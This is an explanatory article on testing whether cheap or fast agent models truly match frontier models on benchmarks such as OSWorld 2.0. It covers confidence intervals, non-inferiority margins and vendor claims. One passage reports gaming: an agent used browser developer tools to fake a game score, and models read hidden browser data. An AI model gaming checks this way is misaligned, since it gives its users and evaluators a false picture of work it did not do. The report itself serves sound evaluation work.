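# Evaluating whether a fast action model matches a slower frontier model on agentic benchmarks

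## What it means to say that a fast model matches a slower one

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as clicking through websites, editing files, running commands and calling other programs, until it finishes a job or stops without finishing. Every action needs at least one call to the model, so a long job on one of the strongest general models can be slow and expensive. Companies therefore sell *fast action models*, which take actions more quickly or more cheaply, and they often advertise that such a model matches a slower or more expensive *reference model* on a published benchmark. Testing this claim takes care because "matches" has several meanings and because both scores would probably change if somebody ran the benchmark again.

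### What an agent benchmark measures

An agent benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks, called the *task suite*, and the tools for running and grading them. Each task has an instruction, such as booking a flight or fixing a bug; an environment for the agent to work in, such as a virtual computer or a copy of a code repository; and a checker, usually a program, that determines afterwards whether the agent did the job. A good checker's result is based on the state of the environment, not on the agent's own account. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a successful booking, when the task counts as done only if the reservation exists in the database.

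The main metric is usually the *success rate*, the share of tasks that the agent completes in full on its first attempt. Some benchmarks add a *partial score*, which gives credit for the checkpoints an agent passes even when it does not finish the task.

A model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the *harness* or scaffold, controls the model's input, which tools it can use and when it stops. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and the harness together. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, reports that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 real software issues, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. The interface used to connect to the model can also affect the score. Epoch AI cites a gap of 23 percentage points that the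 developer MiniMax reported between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

When a company compares its model's score in its own harness with a rival's score in a different harness, the difference reflects both the models and the harnesses. That comparison can be useful to a customer who will buy the whole product, since the customer cares about the combination. But a developer who plans to swap one model for another inside an existing program needs a test that runs both models in the same harness, ideally in that program.

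### Three meanings of "matches"

In its weakest sense, "matches" means that the two models' average scores are close, such as 71% for the fast model and 72% for the reference model. These scores alone don't show whether the gap would still be one point on a second run or on other tasks of the same sort.

A more useful claim is that the fast model's true success rate is at most a stated number of points below the reference model's. That number is the *margin*, the largest loss that a user would still accept as a match. Unlike a remark that two scores are close, this claim can turn out to be false, and an evaluator can work out how much testing is needed to support it.

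The most demanding claim concerns individual tasks. It holds that the fast model succeeds on the tasks where the reference model succeeds. Equal averages do not imply this, as ten invented tasks and two invented agents show:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 60% |
| Agent B | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |

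Both agents score 60%, but tasks 5 and 6 are the only ones they both solve, which is the smallest overlap possible at those scores. A user who replaced agent A with agent B would see a different result on eight of the ten tasks. If that user's daily work looked like tasks 1 to 4, agent B would fail at all of it. Jarmak (2026) also notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that in real comparisons, a given average difference can come from small gains on most tasks, a few large reversals, or each system solving a different subset.

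An agent that runs the same suite twice will often succeed on a somewhat different set of tasks the second time, so some disagreement between two models is to be expected. A fair baseline for their overlap is the overlap between two runs of the reference model.

The claim a buyer needs depends on the work. A limit on the average shortfall is usually enough for a large and mixed stream of jobs. If the buyer has a fixed routine that already runs well on the reference model, they should want results for those tasks in particular, because the average gives little information about them.

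### How much error a success rate carries

Suppose that an agent would succeed on a share *p* of all tasks of a certain kind, and that a benchmark contains *n* of them. The score on one task is either 1 or 0, and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent scores has a variance *n* times smaller. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured success rate and the true one:

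standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing this figure beside every benchmark score. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. It gives the range of true values compatible with the data, in the sense that a procedure of this kind captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For an agent that scores 70%, the arithmetic comes out as follows:

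| Number of tasks | Standard error | 95% interval | Points either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 57% to 83% | about 13 |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 61% to 79% | about 9 |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 66% to 74% | about 4 |

Because *n* sits under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many tasks.

A comparison involves two scores, each with its own error. For separate tests, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If two agents both score 70% on 100 tasks, the difference between them is zero, with an interval of almost 13 points either way. On 500 tasks, the interval is still nearly 6 points either way. Comparing the agents task by task on the same suite usually narrows it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the gap needed on HumanEval, a well-known set of 164 programming problems.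 If two models score around 50% and the analyst treats the results as separate samples, the scores must differ by 11 points before the gap can be distinguished from chance.

Epoch AI ran into the same limit on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. It gave the questions to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with various prompts and sampling settings, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The formula gives a margin of about 6 points either way for a score of 77% on 198 questions. Epoch AI judged the differences not statistically significant, and it saw variation of that size even when it kept the implementation the same.

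The formula needs a reasonable number of both successes and failures. If an agent succeeds on ten tasks out of ten, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. It also assumes that the tasks are independent. Miller's example is MGSM, a mathematics test that poses 250 questions in several languages, for a total of 2,500 items. Treating the items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points for one model, and allowing for the translations raised it to 1.62. If an agent suite draws many of its tasks from one website or code repository, its real confidence interval may also be wider than the one the formula gives.

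One of the two sources of uncertainty in a score is *run-to-run variation*, the change in score when the same agent repeats the same tasks under the same settings. Jarmak gives an example from a tool for testing coding agents, where one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, mostly because of a 0.300 advantage on one task. When Jarmak ran the family three times for each configuration, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the two configurations scored exactly the same on that task.

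*Task-sampling error* is the uncertainty that comes from testing on one set of tasks rather than another of the same kind. It would remain even if each agent did the same thing on every run. In Wang's hypothetical example, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, with no randomness in either model's answers. A's score would typically change by about 5 on another 100 questions from the same source, so B's lead of 2 is no reason to think it is the better model.

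Repeating a run shrinks the first kind of error but not the second. A company that runs a suite five times and publishes the spread of the five scores has measured only run-to-run variation. That is enough to show how the agent does on exactly those tasks, which is rarely what a buyer wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST, the US standards institute, gives a framework for separating that question from how the agent would do on similar tasks. According to a summary by the news site ExecutiveGov, "benchmark accuracy" refers to the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" to the wider population of similar ones. When each task gets a single attempt, the standard error above covers both kinds of error.

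### Why "no significant difference" does not show a match

When intervals are this wide, an evaluator can easily make the mistake of concluding that a fast model and a reference model perform equally well because the difference between them is not statistically significant.

A significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data are hard to reconcile with that assumption. For two success rates, this is nearly equivalent to checking whether the confidence interval for their difference includes zero. If it does, the data are compatible with no difference, but also with every other value in the interval, and some of those values may mean that the fast model is substantially worse.

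Suppose that a fast model scores 60% and its reference model 70%. If each model runs 50 tasks, treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −29 to +9 points. With 100 tasks each, it runs from −23 to +3. Both intervals include zero, so neither test shows a significant difference. With 500 tasks each, the interval runs from −16 to −4, and the fast model is clearly worse. The deficit is ten points in all three cases, but the first two tests are too small to detect it. A company that wants to report "no significant difference" therefore has an incentive to run a small test, the opposite of its incentive when it wants to show that its model is better.

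Medical statisticians have complained for decades about studies that treat a nonsignificant difference as proof of equivalence. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which left them a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they cared about was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

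Researchers still mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of no difference. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) found this mistake in large projects that repeat published experiments, where a non-significant original followed by a non-significant repeat had been counted as a successful replication. With small enough samples, anyone can get such a "success" almost every time. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), written for biologists, explains that an ordinary p-value can count against the hypothesis of no difference but never in its favour. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in the international guidance on trial statistics that it issued in 1998, likewise calls it "inappropriate" to conclude from a non-significant test that a new drug is equivalent to an old one or no worse.

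### The non-inferiority rule

The remedy is to turn the burden of proof around. The test starts from the assumption that the fast model *is* worse by the margin or more, and the data have to rule that out. In terms of intervals, the rule is this: the data show a match within the margin only if the whole 95% confidence interval for (fast minus reference) lies above minus the margin. With *d* for the measured difference and *M* for the margin, the condition is

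*d* − 1.96 × standard error of *d* > −*M*

Statisticians call this *non-inferiority*. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) states the rule in this form, with a 2.5% chance that a new treatment will pass if it is truly worse by the full margin. Equivalence is a stricter standard, which also requires the interval to stay below the positive margin. Buyers of a fast model seldom need equivalence, because they don't mind if it turns out to be better.

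The outcomes can look odd at first. These are invented results with a margin of 5 points:

| Fast minus reference | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 to +4 | Match within the margin |
| 0 | −9 to +9 | Match not shown |
| +2 | −7 to +11 | Match not shown, although the fast model scored higher |
| −3 | −4.5 to −1.5 | Match within the margin, although the fast model is measurably worse |
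| −10 | −14 to −6 | Fast model worse by more than the margin |

The fast model passes the test when the data exclude an unacceptable loss, so it can pass even if it is certainly somewhat worse than the slower model. It can also fail with an identical score, because a small test excludes very little. "Match not shown" therefore does not mean that the fast model is inferior. In the second and third rows, we don't yet know whether it is.

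The conclusion then depends on the margin, which statistics cannot supply. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2025), a review of how trials state their margins, describes the margin as the loss of effectiveness that is acceptable in return for other benefits of the new treatment, such as better safety, lower cost or more convenient use. A cheaper or faster model involves a similar trade-off. The margin should be tight where an agent makes payments unattended and can be looser where a person checks each result. The slower model's success rate matters too, because a five-point drop from 70% raises the failure rate from 30% to 35%, which many users would hardly notice, while the same drop from 95% doubles the failure rate from 5% to 10%.

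The evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen them can always choose a margin large enough for the interval to clear.

The rule grew out of an ethical problem in drug trials. The cleanest way to show that a drug works is to compare it with a placebo, but doctors cannot give a placebo to patients with a dangerous illness when an effective treatment exists. Instead, they compare the new drug with the existing one, and the new drug does not have to be better. A one-sided test for this purpose dates from 1982. It tries to reject the hypothesis that the standard therapy is better by a clinically acceptable amount. Such studies were once called "clinical equivalence trials". The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains that this name is misleading because the aim is to show that the new drug is "not materially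 worse", and it may in fact be better. The European Medicines Agency had already adopted the interval rule, with a margin fixed in the protocol, in its 2005 guideline, which its current draft will replace.

Regulators mostly use non-inferiority tests to establish that a new drug works at all, by showing that it keeps enough of the old drug's known effect. The FDA warns that a drug can pass such a test without being as effective as the old one, or even nearly as effective. A company that says its fast model matches a frontier model is making a stronger claim, about how the two compare, so it needs a margin that can support that claim.

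Drug trials and benchmarks can both fail to detect real differences. FDA regulations have noted since 1985 that similar results for two drugs can mean that both worked or that neither did. A trial therefore needs assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference if one exists. Without it, the European Medicines Agency's draft says, treatments appear more similar than they are, so sloppy work makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely. Similarly, if most tasks in a benchmark are so easy that every agent passes, or if a broken checker fails every agent, two models will score about the same whatever their abilities. Drug trials can guard against this problem with a placebo group. The nearest equivalent in a benchmark is a third agent, known to be weaker, that takes the same test. If its scores can't be distinguished from the reference model's, a small gap between the fast model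 and the reference model is little evidence that the two match.

AI researchers have begun to use the rule for agents. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) applies it to software reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does. An agent counts as non-inferior to the best human analysts if the data rule out a shortfall of more than one point on the study's scale of understanding. *Stateful CARS* (2026), which tests a method for agents that must obey a policy, set a margin of 0.10 in advance and ran six variants of its comparison on the same 15 tasks. It treats the resulting 90 pairs of runs as 15 independent units, because repetition adds no new tasks. Pooled over the variants, the difference in average reward was zero, with an interval from −0.089 to +0.100, so the lower end was just inside the margin. Analysed separately, four of the six variants failed because their intervals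 were too wide, and two variants of a single configuration gave differences of −0.133 and +0.133. The paper concludes that 15 tasks are too few to certify non-inferiority. That seems right, since the pooled difference is zero partly because these two large differences cancel out.

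## Navigator n2 and Sai against frontier models on OSWorld 2.0

In the last week of August 2026, two companies announced that their computer-operating agents had matched or beaten the strongest general models at a lower price. Yutori launched Navigator n2, a 27-billion-parameter model, and two days later Simular presented Sai, an agent that combines several models. Both companies based their claims on a new benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, and highlighted its partial score, which gives credit for unfinished tasks.

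### What OSWorld 2.0 measures

The University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 because agents were getting close to the ceiling of the original OSWorld, whose typical task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) describes 108 tasks, each a complete piece of office, creative or technical work on a Linux desktop. They take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read the reimbursement rules in a PDF, compare receipts in an email account with charges at a bank, look up an employee number in an earlier claim and take account of a new email that arrives while it is working. The lab hosts its own copies of the email service, the bank and 29 other websites to keep them from changing between runs.

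Once the agent stops, a checker compares the final state of the virtual computer with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. Project co-lead Mengqi Yuan says in a talk written up in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) that harder or more important checkpoints carry more weight. The checker ignores the order of events, so an agent that goes wrong early can still earn credit for later checkpoints. Programs do most of the checking. A language model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits its context, and its judgments make up 11.5% of the total score.

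Each task *i* therefore gets a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The benchmark turns these into two overall figures, which *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that teach themselves by exploring, writes out for *N* tasks:

partial score = 100 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_N) / *N*

all-or-nothing score = 100 × (number of tasks with *s*ᵢ = 1) / *N*

The all-or-nothing score is the success rate defined earlier, which XLANG Lab calls "binary" and treats as the primary metric. It can be much lower than the partial score. An agent that satisfied 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a success rate of zero. In the lab's own tests, the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, earned a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks.

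The lab also sets a *step budget*, the maximum number of steps an agent may take before the task ends, and reports results for budgets of 150, 300 and 500. A step is one round in which the agent looks at the screen and responds. Some agents may put several actions into one response, a setting called batching, so the amount of work in a step varies. With batching, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 actions in 103 steps, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 150 actions in 95 steps. Without batching, Claude Opus 4.7 took 318 steps to perform 318 actions.

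### Navigator n2 beside Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5

Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026), the launch post of 26 August, reports a partial score of 65.2% for n2 at an average cost of $1.46 per task and calls the model "frontier-level". Two Anthropic models score higher in its results table, Claude Fable 5 at 66.1% and Claude Opus 5 at 70.6%. Yutori's earlier Navigator models worked only in a browser, but n2 controls a full desktop and can also use the command line and write short programs.

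Simular, which presented Claude Opus 5 as a rival in its own announcement, puts that model's cost at $23.70 per task, about 16 times n2's. Yutori's claim is about a cheap model. It published no time per task, so its results don't show whether n2 is also fast.

Yutori measured n2's score itself, and the two reference scores come from Anthropic. The leaderboard site Steel.dev, which records who ran each published result, describes the Claude Opus 5 figure as the average of five runs with a 500-step budget, judged by Claude Opus 4.8. The Claude Fable 5 figure comes from a comparison table in the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5. XLANG Lab runs some models itself for its official leaderboard, but as of early September it had last updated the leaderboard on 25 June, before n2 existed.

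A gap of 0.9 points between n2 and Claude Fable 5 looks like a match. To find out whether it is one, we need the standard error of each score, which depends on how much the scores vary from task to task. Yutori published neither the individual task scores nor their spread, but a limit on the spread follows from the scale. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average *m*, their variance cannot exceed *m*(1 − *m*). It reaches that value only when every task scores exactly 0 or 1, so the formula for a success rate gives the worst case for a partial score too. For n2 the worst case is

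√(0.652 × 0.348 / 108) = 4.6 points

and Claude Fable 5's figure is almost the same. The standard error of the difference is then 6.5 points, which makes the 95% interval about 13 points either way.

The true interval is probably narrower, because many tasks receive partial scores. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports Claude Opus 4.7's scores on 34 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, which have a standard deviation of 0.35. If n2 and its reference models have the same spread over all 108 tasks, the standard error of a difference is √(2 × 0.35² / 108) = 4.8 points, and the interval is about ±9 points. The 0.35 comes from a different model and fewer than a third of the tasks, so it is only a reasonable guess.

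| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval, widest possible spread | 95% interval, spread of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n2 minus Claude Fable 5 | −0.9 | −13.6 to +11.8 | −10.2 to +8.4 |
| n2 minus Claude Opus 5 | −5.4 | −17.8 to +7.0 | −14.7 to +3.9 |

If a buyer would accept a loss of up to 5 points, the non-inferiority rule requires the lower end of the interval to be above −5. It is well below −5 in all four cases, so Yutori's figures do not show a match with either model. They also don't show that n2 is worse by more than 5 points, since every interval extends above −5.

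If the true gap to Claude Fable 5 is 0.9 points and the spread is 0.35, about 560 similar tasks would be enough to establish a match. The measured gap to Claude Opus 5 is already wider than the margin, so more tasks would help only if that gap shrank.

Comparing scores task by task would normally narrow these intervals because some tasks are hard for every agent, but the gain may be modest here. *LongHorizon-Harness* also ran Claude Opus 4.7 in a second harness on the same 34 tasks. The differences between the paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with about 0.52 if the two sets of scores had been unrelated. On 108 tasks, that would narrow the interval from about ±10 points to about ±9. Scores from two different models might be more or less correlated than these, which come from one model in two harnesses.

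Besides sampling error, several details of how people run the benchmark could move a score by as much as the 0.9 points between n2 and Claude Fable 5:

- A single task that goes from full credit to none changes the average by 0.93 points.
- Anthropic noted that both Claude Fable 5 and its successor scored zero on certain tasks because safeguards intervened, according to the write-up of Yuan's talk. A customer would run into those refusals too, but they reveal little about how well the model operates a computer.
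- Yuan and colleagues compared four possible judging models with human graders on 20 tasks, and agreement ranged from 93.6% to 98.6% of the judged score. Applied to the 11.5% of the total that a model judges, the worst of these could shift a result by about 0.7 points if all its errors went the same way.
- Claude Opus 4.8 has 54.8% in the lab's own run and 55.7% in Anthropic's table.

Yutori says it generated more than 10,000 practice tasks in the two months before the launch, each with its own checker, and used failures by earlier versions of the model to choose new ones. XLANG Lab had by then made the benchmark's tasks and websites public, and the launch post does not describe a check for overlap between the practice tasks and the test. Training on similar tasks is a legitimate way to build a specialist, but it could make n2 better at this benchmark than at a buyer's work.

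Within days, the top scores had risen. On 3 September, Yutori's own *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%. Taken at face value, n2 trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 12.7 points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 22 points at a spread of 0.35, so it was measurably behind. But the comparison is shaky because Anthropic said it had modified tasks and grading for its run. A claim to be "frontier-level" needs to give a date and name the reference model.

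### What happens when the step budget changes

Yutori's leaderboard gives n2's partial score at all three step budgets, next to GPT-5.5. XLANG Lab ran GPT-5.5, and Yutori supplied the n2 figures. Both agents could batch their actions. These are the results with a margin of 5 points and a spread of 0.35:

| Step budget | n2 | GPT-5.5 | Difference | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
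| 150 | 45.5% | 46.7% | −1.2 | −10.5 to +8.1 | Match not shown |
| 300 | 62.0% | 49.5% | +12.5 | +3.2 to +21.8 | Match within the margin, and n2 ahead |
| 500 | 65.2% | 49.5% | +15.7 | +6.4 to +25.0 | Match within the margin, and n2 ahead |

The verdicts also hold under the widest possible spread, although the interval at 300 steps would then include zero. So n2 passes the test against GPT-5.5 with a limit of 300 steps but not with a limit of 150. The 150-step row is the only one that does not show a match, even though its scores are the closest.

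GPT-5.5's scores hardly change because it usually stops by itself long before the limit. Yuan and colleagues classified how each run ended and found that a lack of steps or time substantially limited only one of GPT-5.5's 108 runs, compared with 26 of Claude Opus 4.7's runs. With one action per step, Claude Opus 4.7 has partial scores of 20.3%, 39.8% and 49.1% at the three budgets. It trails GPT-5.5 by 26 points at 150 steps and by less than half a point at 500.

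A higher step budget isn't inherently unfair. If a cheap model reaches the right result in 400 steps and the customer doesn't mind waiting, the number of steps is irrelevant. But customers usually do care about time or money, and step counts measure both poorly. One model's step may be a single click after two seconds, while another's may be a batch of ten actions after a minute of reasoning. An evaluator testing a fast action model should set the limit in minutes or dollars, at the level where a real user would give up. OpenAI has started to account for time. According to Steel.dev, it tested GPT-6 Astra with simulated delays and reported about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

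### Sai's 73% "success rate"

Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) first appeared on 28 August with results for OSWorld 2.0. The announcement credits Sai with "a 73% success rate", but that figure is the partial score, as the chart captions correctly label it. One caption also gives the share of tasks that Sai completed in full, 28.25%, or about 30 of the 108. Together, the two numbers imply that Sai earned about 62% of the available credit on the tasks it did not finish.

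The wording led to a misreading the next day. In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) wrote on the news site Auton AI News that roughly three-quarters of the tasks could run "without human intervention", and discussed the cost of a "27% failure rate". Under the benchmark's definition of completion, Sai failed on about 72% of the tasks. A company that planned staff time from the article would have had more than two and a half times as many unfinished jobs as it expected. Some would need only a small correction, but somebody would first have to find out what was wrong.

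Simular compared Sai's 73.0% with the scores that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5 (70.57%) and OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol (62.57%). At a spread of 0.35, the interval for Sai minus GPT-5.6 Sol runs from about +1 to +20 points, which narrowly supports a lead for Sai. The interval for Sai minus Claude Opus 5 runs from about −7 to +12 points, which does not establish that Sai is better or, with a margin of 5 points, that the two match.

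The success rates are less favourable to Sai. Simular compares Sai's 28.25% with 23.14% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.10% for the older Claude Opus 4.7, but gives no figure for Claude Opus 5. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 27.34% and Claude Opus 5 at 31.43% at maximum effort. On those numbers, Sai leads GPT-5.6 Sol by about one point instead of five and trails Claude Opus 5 by about three. With intervals of about 12 points either way, none of these differences is distinguishable from chance.

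These scores also come from interested parties. Snorkel AI, a data company, supported the benchmark as a partner, and three of its staff advised on the paper. Another adviser, Xin Eric Wang, holds a position at Simular. Steel.dev says that reproductions independent of the benchmark's makers are still rare.

Sai also differs from n2 in that it "orchestrates a mixture of frontier and specialist models", according to Simular. It sends difficult steps to one or more of the strongest general models and uses smaller ones for jobs such as finding a button on the screen. It also writes code to carry out long stretches of a task, which reduces the number of calls to an expensive model. When Sai scores higher than Claude Opus 5, this is evidence that a good harness can get more out of frontier models for less money, but it doesn't support the idea that a small model can replace them.

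That result is still useful to someone who wants to buy a finished agent. Sai reportedly costs $15.70 per task, about two-thirds of the $23.70 for Claude Opus 5. The harness can also make a large difference on this benchmark. *LongHorizon-Harness*, for example, raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's partial score from 21.5% to 35.2%. But Sai's score depends on models that other companies control, and if one of those companies changes or withdraws a model, the score no longer describes the product.

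### Choosing between partial scores and finished tasks

The two metrics can rank the same systems in opposite orders. This happens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at two levels of reasoning effort in Snorkel AI's listing, and with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both with batching, in the lab's paper. All four results are for 500 steps.

| Agent | Partial score | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
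| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 33.9% | 9.3% | $14.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort | 41.5% | 8.3% | $22.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | $25.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% | $33.60 |

Extra reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score by 7.6 points, but the model completed nine tasks instead of ten. One task is well within the noise, and 7.6 points is inside the interval of about 9 points at a spread of 0.35. A seller therefore couldn't safely use the success rates to claim that the cheaper setting matches the expensive one, or the partial scores to claim that the expensive one is clearly better. The two measures also give different comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have almost the same partial score, although Claude Opus 4.7 finished about 20 tasks and GPT-5.5 finished 14.

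Yuan and colleagues interpret their results as showing that any strong agent can make partial progress with more computation, but better agents more often turn that progress into completed tasks. A cheaper model can therefore come close to a frontier model on partial score while completing fewer tasks. Yutori has not published a success rate for n2, but other models with partial scores between 62% and 68% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard complete between 27% and 33% of the tasks. If n2 is like them, it completes about three tasks in ten.

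Completion rates also fell as tasks got longer. In the lab's tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models the lab plotted completed any task that takes more than 163 minutes, although their partial scores stayed high.

Partial scores are still worth reporting. The lab adopted them because pass-or-fail grading gives the same score to an agent that did nothing and one that did nearly everything but skipped a final check. Partial scores also separate systems much better when few tasks end in success. MiniMax M3, a cheap Chinese model, finished 4.6% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort finished 8.3%. That difference of 3.7 points is within the margin of error, which is about 6.5 points either way. Their partial scores are 22.3% and 41.5%, a gap of 19 points, which is far outside the margin of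 error. MiniMax M3 and another Chinese model, Kimi 2.6, have identical success rates, with five tasks finished each.

Publishers of rankings differ on whether to emphasize the partial score or the success rate. Steel.dev orders its table by partial score because the success rates are too low to distinguish the systems. Epoch AI charts the success rate and keeps the partial score in its downloadable data.

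The right metric for judging whether two models match depends on how the agent's work will be used. If a person checks and completes each job, an expense claim that is 80% done may save most of the effort, so the partial score is a fair guide, provided that the checkpoint weights resemble the buyer's priorities. If the agent submits the claim by itself, an error in one field can make the whole claim useless, so the success rate is the right metric. A company that publishes both, as Simular did in its captions, lets readers choose, but it should use "success rate" only for tasks that the agent completed.

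### Scores from different releases

Benchmark maintainers repair faulty tasks and close loopholes, and each repair can change the scores. Yuan and colleagues therefore label each release of OSWorld 2.0 separately and advise comparing results only within one release. They used the 24 June 2026 release in their paper. Another followed on 8 August, and OSWorld 2.1 was out by October. Yutori did not state in its launch post which release it ran n2 on.

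Simular describes a grading change for a task that asks the agent to play Chrome's dinosaur game until it reaches a target score. Claude Opus 4.7 gave up on the game, opened the browser's developer tools, set the score to 150 and sent that number to the server. The older checker accepted this, but the current one gives zero to any run that uses the developer tools. The new rule is sensible, but it means that an agent that cheated this way scores lower even though the agent itself hasn't changed. Such shortcuts may not be rare. XLANG Lab examined runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that each model had read hidden browser data in 14 of the 108 tasks. It is unknown how many of those runs a stricter checker would reject.

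The rows of a published leaderboard can differ in several such ways at once. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra comes from the "offline subset" of the August release, which *RSIAgent* describes as 82 of the 108 tasks. Google used the same subset for Gemini 4 Argon and reported the best of three runs, which tends to overstate single-run performance. A subset can also be easier or harder than the full suite. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 55.8% on the 34 tasks in *LongHorizon-Harness*, almost seven points above its score on the full suite. A single failed task also affects the average more when there are fewer tasks. In the *RSIAgent* experiments, one task had no valid score because its setup failed, and the researchers counted it as zero, which can lower an agent's score by up to 1.2 points out of 100 when there are 82 tasks.

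The OSWorld release used may affect scores considerably. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice at maximum effort with the same batching, once with a partial score of 68.31% and a success rate of 31.43%, and once with 77.67% and 44.33%. The page does not explain the difference, but Simular quotes 77.67% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.1, so the two rows probably belong to different releases. If so, the change of release added about 9 points to the partial score and 13 to the success rate, more than the gap between n2 and either of its reference models.

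Sai's later results fit that reading. On 2 October, Simular added to its announcement that Sai had a partial score of 77.3% on OSWorld 2.1 and completed 41.7% of the tasks, at $14.34 each. The success rate had risen by more than 13 points since August, about as much as the difference between the two Claude Opus 5 rows, so most of the rise may come from the change of benchmark rather than a better agent. Sai's partial score is 0.4 points below Claude Opus 5's 77.67% on OSWorld 2.1, although it would look like a lead of almost 7 points if compared with Opus 5's original 70.6%.

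Simular therefore describes Sai as "on par with" Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.1, although it still claims in the announcement's title that Sai beats Opus 5. If OSWorld 2.1 also has 108 tasks with a spread of 0.35, the interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +9 points, which is too wide to show that the two match within 5 points. Sai's success rate is 2.6 points lower than Opus 5's.

The October update also gives a partial score of 79.4% "counting repeated runs", but Simular does not explain the phrase. If Simular averaged several runs, 79.4% would be a better estimate of Sai's ability than the score from a single run. If it kept the best attempt at each task, repeated runs could only raise the score, and the result would not be comparable with the other models' first-attempt scores. Until Simular explains the method, 77.3% is the figure to compare. Simular has published the full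 record of Sai's OSWorld 2.1 runs. With the same records for Claude Opus 5, an outsider could replace the assumed spread with the real one and compare the two agents task by task.

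## Holo3 on OSWorld-Verified, where the maintainers run the test

Most of the OSWorld 2.0 scores came from companies that sell agents. For the original OSWorld, XLANG Lab keeps a leaderboard called OSWorld-Verified, and for each entry it either runs the agent itself or reviews the records of someone else's run. In August 2026, a small, cheap model from H Company scored three points below Claude Opus 5 on that leaderboard. The lab's check removes most of the doubt about whether the score is genuine, but it doesn't reduce the statistical error.

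### What the maintainers check

OSWorld has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, most of them far shorter than those in OSWorld 2.0. In one, the agent has to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, and in another it has to fill the background of an image with green. Evaluators may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive and run the other 361, according to XLANG Lab's project website, *OSWorld*.

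XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing them in April 2024, and users still found about 300 faults over the next 15 months. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the repair, which took about ten people two months. Some websites had changed or had started to block automated visitors. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some checkers rejected valid solutions. For example, one task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and an agent can reasonably change the empty line between them or leave it alone. The team mostly rewrote the checkers and kept the tasks, so that new scores would stay roughly comparable with earlier ones. It also let a checker for text documents award fractions of a point, so the leaderboard's "success rate" may include a little partial credit.

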